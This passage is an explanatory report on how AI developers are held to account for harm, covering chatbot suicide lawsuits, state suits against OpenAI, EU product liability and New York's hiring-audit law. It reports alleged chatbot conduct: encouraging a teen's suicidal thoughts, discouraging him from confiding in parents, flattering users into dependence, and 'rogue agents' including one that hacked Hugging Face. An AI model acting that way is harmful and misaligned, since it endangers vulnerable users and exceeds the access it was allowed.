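# How AI developers are held to account for harm, and how industry codes compare with regulation

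## What accountability means for an AI developer

AI accountability is the arrangements that make companies explain and answer for the harm their artificial intelligence systems do. These systems now rank job applicants, influence which patients get extra care, and hold conversations with hundreds of millions of people a week. Some deprive people of a job or a fair loan, or give advice that leads to someone getting hurt. Algorithmic harm is injury, loss, discrimination or wider social damage to which an automated system contributed. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, such as an employer or a hospital.

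No single institution deals with harm caused by AI. American courts apply law developed in cases about cars, employers and publishers, while the European Union has passed a dedicated AI law. Developers have also written their own promises and codes, and governments have backed some of them. Whether a code can replace a binding rule depends on what "accountable" means, and the word is vague enough that a company can call itself accountable because it has published a page of principles.

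### An actor and a forum

Much of the scholarship on AI borrows a stricter definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which the political scientist Mark Bovens wrote with European officials in mind. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a regulator, an auditor, a board or sometimes the public.

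*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, groups all this into three steps. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The developer first has to explain to the forum how it tested the model, what it knew about bad medical advice, and why it released the product anyway. The forum then questions that explanation and judges the developer's conduct. The last step is the consequence, which may be a fine, an order to change the product or, if the developer behaved well, a finding that it acted properly.

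Scholars have disagreed about whether the last step, the possibility of a sanction, belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because it distinguishes an actor who must answer from one who is merely passing on information. Bad publicity counts as a sanction, and the forum need not impose a sanction or have the power to do so itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anybody, but they report to parliaments that can put pressure on a minister.

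The obligation can also be informal, or one that the actor chose to take on, as with a voluntary audit. Voluntary codes can therefore meet the definition, but only if someone outside the company can demand an explanation and impose consequences for a poor one.

### Transparency, blame and liability

Transparency is often mistaken for accountability. A developer may publish its test results, or a model card (a short document on a model's intended uses and limits), and still answer to nobody, because no forum has to read the material or can act on it. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability, because a forum without information has little to ask about. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe a related mistake, in which computer scientists treat accountability as a good quality that software itself can have and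 set out to build "accountable AI". A regulator can summon or fine the company behind the software, but not the software itself.

Moral responsibility is a matter of blame. On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, people are to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it. They can be to blame without answering to a forum, so an engineer who hid a failed safety test is blameworthy even if nobody finds out. A forum may also summon an actor who isn't to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that it may do so because the actor holds a senior position, can explain what happened or has a lot of money.

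Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse liability with responsibility as a whole. Claimants can receive compensation without anyone having to explain the harm. For example, about 60 per cent of awards from the American vaccine-injury fund come from settlements, which the government agrees to without concluding that a vaccine was to blame, according to Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. A developer that settles a lawsuit on confidential terms may likewise compensate its users without telling them what went wrong.

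### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. A standard illustration is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. After the accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, as Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* recounts. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the barriers in 2022 and found that machine learning had mostly made them harder to overcome.

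"Many hands" means that so many people contributed to a system that nobody can easily say whose fault a failure was. Machine learning adds contributors at every step. One team decides what the model should predict, another assembles the data, others choose a design, run the training many times and pick the best result, and another group monitors the model in use. They often start from a pre-trained model that many people at a different company built. A bias can enter with the dataset and grow during model selection. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such a harm as a solvable technical problem. A forum can also use a shortcut that Bovens describes for public agencies, which is to treat the organisation as a single actor, hold it to account for the collective result, and leave it to sort out internally who did what. This works well enough inside one company but helps much less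 when several companies contributed to the system.

Bugs become a barrier to accountability when programmers present them as inevitable. With ordinary software this excuse weakens over time, since an error that any modern debugging tool would catch starts to look like negligence. Machine learning makes the excuse plausible again, because a model that works from statistical patterns will get some cases wrong even when everybody did careful work. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developer can claim to have expected some misses. If accuracy drops after release, the developer can call that a bug too, even though the cause may be that the patients in the clinic differ from those in the test data.

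Developers can also avoid accountability by blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. In machine learning, developers often blame the mathematics. A developer can say that its detector performs within the promised error rate, as if that rate were a given, when somebody decided that 94 per cent accuracy was good enough for release. Changing only the order of the training examples can also noticeably change how well a tumour detector works, and developers tend to blame the difference on chance.

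Hilbert's reply to this excuse suits current chatbots and agents. Humans choose every machine-learning system's objective, data, setting and safeguards. A language model is in effect a die with astronomically many sides. Its maker chose the shape of the die, and so should answer for the categories of harm it could foresee, even though it never picked the particular sentence that came up. This seems right, and it rules out blaming the machine, but it relies heavily on foresight. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company may not even be aware that it has created a risk, and if no company in the chain could have known, a test based on foresight may leave nobody to pay. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

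Nissenbaum used the term "ownership without liability" for software vendors' practice of claiming strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility in their licences for anything the products did. AI vendors still cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and manufacturers blame the person at the controls, as in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Cobbe and colleagues argue that cloud delivery has strengthened the vendor's position, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it, withdraw it or cut off a customer at will, under a standard contract that still disclaims responsibility for whatever happens downstream. The technology does not require this arrangement, which rests on contract and law that courts and legislatures can change.

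### The supply chain

An AI product usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of exam-proctoring software. Amazon supplied a facial recognition service, another firm repackaged it as a tool for supervising exams, and universities bought the tool. Amazon is the model developer, the second firm is the application builder, and the universities are the deployers. The users are the staff who read the alerts, and the affected people are the students.

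Suppose the software fails to recognise a student's face and reports an impostor. The student knows only the university. The university knows the firm that sold it the tool, but has probably never seen how the underlying model was tested. Amazon may not know that exams are involved. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each party can see its "accountability horizon", and put it at one or two steps along the chain. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was developed and what people use it for, and in many cases nobody knows both.

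AI supply chains differ in length, and one company can hold several positions in a chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. A user harmed by ChatGPT therefore has an obvious company to pursue. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, never uses the hiring software, and several companies may be involved in it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists data vendors, model developers, platform providers and deploying organisations as sharing responsibility for hiring systems. Cen and colleagues began with 36 model providers, searched more than 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations. Their map leaves out private deals, and the contracts that decide who bears legal risk are seldom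 public.

EU data protection law gives the main duties to the "controller" of personal data. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the controller is likely to be the customer of an AI service, often a small firm with no access to the model, while the provider that built the model and dictated the contract claims the lesser role of "processor". Newer EU law spreads duties more widely. The AI Act assigns obligations along the AI supply chain and treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, and the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out.

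*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes, as a general principle, keeping the regulated user of the system primarily responsible while also weighing what each other party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The principle is fair but hard to apply, because somebody has to prove each party's share and the companies hold most of the evidence. Hilbert would shift the burden of proof to the company. If a system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the law would presume a defect, and the company would have to show that it took adequate care and had no reasonable safer design.

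### Harm without a claimant

All of this assumes a person who can show an injury. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes harm to individuals, groups and society, and argues that remedies for individual and group harm do not always suit harm to society. *Visualising societal harms of AI* (LSE, 2023) gives the example of someone whom the police wrongfully prosecute because of a biased face recognition match. That person is an identifiable victim, and group harm is a sum of such injuries. Hilbert cites a discriminatory surcharge that cost Black and Latinx borrowers in the United States $765 million a year in extra interest. A single borrower may lose too little to justify a lawsuit and cannot see what other people pay, but each loss is an amount of money lost by a particular person, which a class action or a regulator could in principle recover.

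Harm to society is more than the sum of private losses. If machine-written falsehoods make an election less trustworthy, every voter has lost something, but perhaps none can show a judge an injury. A civil court generally requires a claimant who suffered a harm that the law recognises and a defendant who caused it. Cooper and colleagues describe how claims fail because the court does not recognise the kind of harm or will not certify the victims as a class. There may also be no wrongdoer. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and so miss the cumulative effects of AI systems that are each lawful.

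A public body can sue in place of the missing claimant if the law allows it. The plaintiff in *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* is a state, and *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the case as a test of whether existing law applies to what a company's models and agents do. Legislatures can also impose duties that apply before harm occurs. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups can question developers, but Bovens doubted that answering to such groups always amounts to full accountability, because they often lack any power to judge or punish.

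### Three kinds of rule and five questions

The standards for a developer's conduct can come from industry, government or both. Under self-regulation, companies write and police their own rules, often as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own. Under co-regulation, a law sets the duties, and companies can sign up to a code of practice, a written set of measures that gives them an accepted way to meet those duties. Under regulation, a public authority sets binding rules and can penalise companies that break them.

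Bovens asked four questions about any accountability arrangement: to whom the actor answers, who the actor is, which conduct is at issue and why the actor feels obliged. When comparing codes with laws, it also helps to ask about evidence and consequences, because a code and a statute can call for the same safety test from the same company and differ only in whether an outsider can check the result and what happens if the company skips the test.

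1. Who answers? It may be the model developer, the application builder, the deployer or several of them, and the company that answers is not always the one that could have prevented the harm.
2. To whom? A court, a regulator, a board and the press want different things from the same company, and a developer may satisfy one of them while ignoring the rest.
3. For what standard? This can be a statute, a general duty of care, an industry code or a document that the developer wrote for itself and can rewrite.
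4. On what evidence? The forum may be able to compel internal records or send in its own testers. Otherwise it has to rely on what the company chooses to publish.
5. With what consequence? Damages, fines, a forced change to the product and public embarrassment all count. What a forum has done in earlier cases matters here as much as what its rules allow.

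## Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

In the United States, anyone who can show an injury can sue the company they blame, without waiting for a regulator to act. Since 2024, families have sued the makers of chatbots over the suicides of children who had spent months talking to them. The two best-known cases are *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. *Garcia* settled, and *Raine* was still in its early stages in the autumn of 2026, so neither has produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death. The early rulings still affect which claims against a developer can go forward.

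### What a plaintiff must prove

Most of these suits combine two kinds of claim. One is negligence, which concerns how the company behaved. The plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty to take care, that it failed to meet that duty, that the failure caused the injury, and that the law compensates that sort of injury. A developer that skipped its usual tests for conversations about self-harm may well have been negligent, while one that tested carefully and missed something may not have been, even if the harm was just as severe.

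Product liability is strict, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless. She has to prove that what it sold is a product, that the product had a defect, and that the defect injured someone. A defect can be a fault in a single unit, a dangerous design or a missing warning, and the chatbot suits rely on the last two. The Raines, for instance, argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal. California has a second test for design defects, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). If the plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers.

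A death clearly counts as damage, but causation is much harder to prove. The plaintiff has to show that the company's failure or the product's defect probably made a real difference, and many people who die by suicide were unwell before they first used the app. The plaintiff usually needs the full chat logs and expert witnesses to show this.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with "Characters", software personas modelled on fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without a Character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He also withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed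 social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with the Character, and killed himself moments afterwards.

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked before. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge must assume that everything in the complaint is true and decide only whether it would amount to a valid claim. Conway's May 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case proceed. It made no finding about what happened to Sewell or why.

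#### Is a chatbot a product?

The defendants argued that product liability law didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They have rejected suits that blamed a video game for a stabbing and *Dungeons & Dragons* material for a suicide, because the alleged harm came from the content. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where it allegedly distracted a driver, because that claim concerned the app's design.

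Conway took the same approach. Garcia complained about what the Characters had written to Sewell, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or filter out indecent content, and made its Characters imitate human habits such as stammering. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects like these, rather than from the ideas it expressed.

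In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) called this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it says to people. The objection is strongest for human mannerisms such as stammering, which a Character expresses in words. It is weaker for a missing age check, which a plaintiff can describe without quoting any messages, although she would still have to explain what her child read in the app. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids mandatory online age checks, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring such checks on pornographic websites. The ruling weakens his argument, though a general chat app is a different case.

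#### Is its output protected speech?

The First Amendment was the defendants' broadest defence, because it would have blocked every claim. They argued that users have a right to receive what the Characters write, rather than claiming rights for the chatbot or relying on their own right to publish. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a court had once allowed a beer seller to challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers.

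However, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, and she left the question open for later in the case. The defendants had compared Characters to figures in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how the two were alike. In her view, speech has to express something. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes any expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

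Goldman found this baffling, since speech is stringing words together, and thought the only real question was who the speaker was. The free-speech group FIRE supported Character Technologies' request for an immediate review of the ruling. Their position has some merit, because if a chatbot's answers were not speech, a government could presumably censor them freely. But a developer can lose a lawsuit over speech, as newspapers do when they libel someone, so calling the output speech would not by itself have settled whether Garcia could recover damages.

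#### Duty, warnings and Google

Against the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. Florida law generally imposes no duty to stop people from harming themselves unless the defendant has taken custody of them, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son. Conway relied on a broader rule, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app, which was enough for the negligence claim to proceed. The claim about missing warnings could also proceed because she said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known of its dangers.

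The claims against Google matter to other developers that supply models to smaller firms. Shazeer and De Freitas built a chatbot called LaMDA at Google, but in 2021 the company refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and founded Character Technologies, and in 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, that Google supplied cloud computing tailored to the start-up's needs, and that Google's own staff had warned about the dangers. Conway allowed her to pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting.

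The order does not make every company whose model ends up in somebody else's app strictly liable for whatever the app does, as Goldman worried it could. Conway said that Garcia's claim would have failed if she had alleged only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. The claim survived because Garcia alleged much closer involvement by Google, which never had to answer those allegations with evidence.

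One of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, failed. In Florida, such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact. Conway also said that the conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother.

#### The settlement

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before Conway could return to these questions. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement included Google and the two founders. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

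So Character Technologies and Google never had to explain in open court what they knew. Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order, but judges elsewhere can decline to follow it because it comes from a trial court.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Their claims are wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

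An important part of the Raines' case is their claim that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they can prove this, it would be useful evidence of a design defect, because it is hard to call a safer design impractical when the company uses it elsewhere.

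OpenAI's main defense is that ChatGPT did not cause the death. In a November 2025 filing, it called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows the chatbot was not the cause. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. A jury could take the referrals as proof that OpenAI's safeguards worked, or it could ask why OpenAI had not designed the software to end the conversation if it had detected danger that often. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim if ChatGPT contributed substantially to his death.

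California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still contest whether the design was defective and whether the defect contributed to the harm.

No court has ruled on the merits of these arguments. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), joined *Raine* with 11 other suits from around California so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also froze all 12 cases until a judge took charge, barring motions over disputed evidence and further challenges to the complaints.

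Joining the cases makes some sense because they involve the same product and defendants, and separate judges might contradict one another, as lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs argued when they asked for it. The plaintiffs' shared theory is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent on it, by giving it a lasting memory of intimate details, a show of human empathy and a habit of agreeing with whatever users feel. But joining the cases meant a wait for the Raines, who had sued months before most of the others. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Mike Swift, 2026) reported that lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines filed, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the team of lawyers who would lead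 the plaintiffs' side (*San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, MLex, 2026).

Other suits test how far a developer's duty extends beyond its users. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Foreseeability depends partly on what the gunman typed, and it is harder for the plaintiff to show than in *Garcia* because the harm came through another person's crime.

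### The states sue OpenAI

Attorneys general, the American states' chief legal officers, can sue on behalf of the public. They had already used this power against social media companies. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over whether it had addicted teenagers. Scripps News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026) put the total at $17 billion. Marc Levy's later Associated Press article, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), put it at $18 billion and reported that the deal settled claims by nearly every state.

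Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia did the same, each in its own state court. The eight states coordinated their suits and used the same outside lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical, as Tim Bernard and Justin Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

The states' main claim is that OpenAI broke state consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses to mislead their customers, by telling parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite examples of the chatbot encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan suicide or violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Separately, they allege public nuisance, a claim that lets a state sue over conduct that endangers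 the health of its residents generally.

A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty that the Raines face, because an attorney general generally has to prove only that OpenAI made misleading claims about its product, not that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death. But the claim depends on what the company said, so it is harder to bring against a developer that promises very little. Many state consumer protection laws also cover practices that are unfair without being deceptive.

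The states also treat OpenAI's voluntary promises as part of the deception. They say its non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned, and its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which it did not keep, helped create a false appearance of safety. OpenAI did not write either one as a promise to ChatGPT's customers, and it can argue that no parent relied on them. But if a court accepts the states' argument, a company could have to pay for breaking a commitment that carries no penalty of its own.

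Besides harm to children, the complaints cite OpenAI's rogue agents, including the one that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can give certain assurances about them, as Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*. A judge in a consumer-protection case can readily order a company to stop making false claims, but deciding what research it may do is a much bigger step, which legislatures have so far been reluctant to take.

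OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children and will keep improving them. It told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. The lawsuits are about the heaviest users, though, and an average gives little information about them. The company also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

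OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. All of the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states respond that the new version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Those tests are relevant to what a court should order OpenAI to change now, but they cannot show whether the company's earlier statements were misleading.

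### What lawsuits can achieve besides compensation

A plaintiff can use a lawsuit to obtain information that no company would publish. In American litigation, each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. In a chatbot case, this could cover design decisions, test results and internal warnings. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that judges have increasingly looked at particular features of software instead of asking whether software in general is a product. More cases therefore reach discovery, and companies can face extensive demands for internal records even in cases they eventually win. The public may still see little of this material, because judges often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents confidential.

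Courts can also act before a claim is proved at trial. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Within days, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing in May, as Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order gave her protection that a payment years later could not have, although it was temporary, affected one account and maintained a suspension that OpenAI had already imposed.

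Companies sometimes change their products while a case is pending. OpenAI published a list of planned improvements to its safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. The lawsuits probably contributed, but legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so it is hard to say how much. A voluntary change also lacks the force of a court order, so the company can reverse it.

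### Where lawsuits fall short

These lawsuits are slow and expensive. The lawyers who asked to combine the ChatGPT cases predicted disputes over terabytes of data and testimony from many company and expert witnesses. Few families could pay for that, so they depend on campaigning organisations or on lawyers who work for a share of the winnings, and those lawyers have good reason to prefer cases with severe injuries and clear chat logs. Even combining the cases does not bring them all before one judge. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, so that case runs alongside the California ones.

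Private settlements are a more serious problem for accountability. A family may reasonably prefer money and an end to the case over years of litigation about their child's death, and the company avoids a public judgment and a precedent. Meta also settled privately with a Kentucky school district that had sought more than $60 million, on terms that JURIST's *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children's mental health* (2026) describes as confidential. The district had also asked the court to make Meta's products less addictive, and the public cannot tell whether it won any such changes. Meta's settlement with the states was much more open, since both the payment and the safety measures were announced, but those measures bind only Meta.

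Lawsuits also work poorly for small or widely shared harms. *Garcia* and *Raine* each involve one identifiable child, a detailed record of conversations and a death. The states' complaints against OpenAI also mention bad tax advice and harm to critical thinking, which few individuals could sue over. A state can raise these harms more easily, but it still has to persuade a judge that an existing law covers them.

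### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made it easier to sue over defective software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Like the old law, it makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. It changes what counts as a product and how an injured person can prove a claim.

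The directive now expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A European family would therefore not have to establish that a chatbot is a product rather than a service, the issue Garcia and Character Technologies disputed. They could still face a similar dispute, because the directive's preamble excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book. A judge may have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is information or a malfunction of the software. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

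The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, as in the United States, but the directive offers help with each step:

- If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
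- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- If the case is so technically complex that the claimant would still face excessive difficulty, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant has to show that what the court is to presume is at least likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts in many EU countries have given claimants little power to obtain an opponent's documents, so disclosure is a bigger change for Europe than it would be for America, where discovery already reaches further. The presumptions would matter more than disclosure to a family like the Raines. A company in OpenAI's position could still point to a teenager's earlier suicidal thoughts, but if the court presumed causation, the company would have to prove that something other than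 the defect caused the death.

Under the directive, a company also cannot escape liability for a defect that arises after release from an update under its control or from its failure to provide a security update. If the company's update substantially modifies a product, the modified version counts as newly placed on the market. An older chatbot could therefore come under the new rules, although judges will have to decide which updates are substantial. A company also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person, which removes one of the protections that Nissenbaum criticised software vendors for writing into their licences.

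In most member states, one defence still open to a manufacturer is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This may help developers whose models behave in ways that surprise everyone. But the standard is what anyone in the field could have known, so the defence would not help a developer that failed to read the published research.

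Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use for work. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not count by themselves. A rejected job applicant, for example, could not use the directive to sue the maker of a hiring tool, although American applicants have begun to sue such vendors under discrimination law.

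A second law, the AI Liability Directive, was supposed to fill part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, including discrimination claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so later that year. People in the EU who sue a developer for carelessness therefore still rely on national law, and the rules of proof differ between countries.

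## Mandatory bias audits and vendor liability in hiring software

A rejected job applicant rarely knows whether software influenced the decision or how it treated other applicants. New York City tried to change this with Local Law 144, which requires employers to have their hiring software tested for bias every year and publish the results. The city passed the law in 2021, becoming the first government to require such audits of commercial software, and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law puts every duty on employers, although most of them rent the software and cannot inspect how it works. The best-known attempt to hold a vendor liable as well is the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*.

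### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or supported by other evidence. If a recruiter gives a résumé score the same weight as an interview, the software falls outside the law.

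The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains that an employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents, gives the notice period as ten business days. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and tell candidates they can ask for another selection process. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the employer can refuse this request unless another law, such as disability law, requires an alternative. What DLA Piper calls a right to opt out is therefore weak, and most candidates can avoid the software only by not applying.

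The city's rules bar anyone from auditing a tool that they helped to develop, distribute or use. Auditors also cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the rules leave much to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer can also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if it discloses the choice.

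Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming a single violation each day. Applicants cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the city.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 180 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 60 men (30 per cent) and 36 women (20 per cent). The men's ratio is 1 because they have the highest rate, and the women's ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic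 groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. In the example, the software would have to put forward at least 44 women to reach 0.8. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination, and a higher one does not clear the employer.

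Local Law 144 requires the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software without breaking city law, though it might face a claim under federal law.

The ratio cannot show whether the software picks people who are good at the job. The law requires it only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can miss discrimination against older or disabled applicants. Employers may also omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios based on a handful of people vary widely. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out a fifth of all ratios under this exception, mostly those for indigenous groups.

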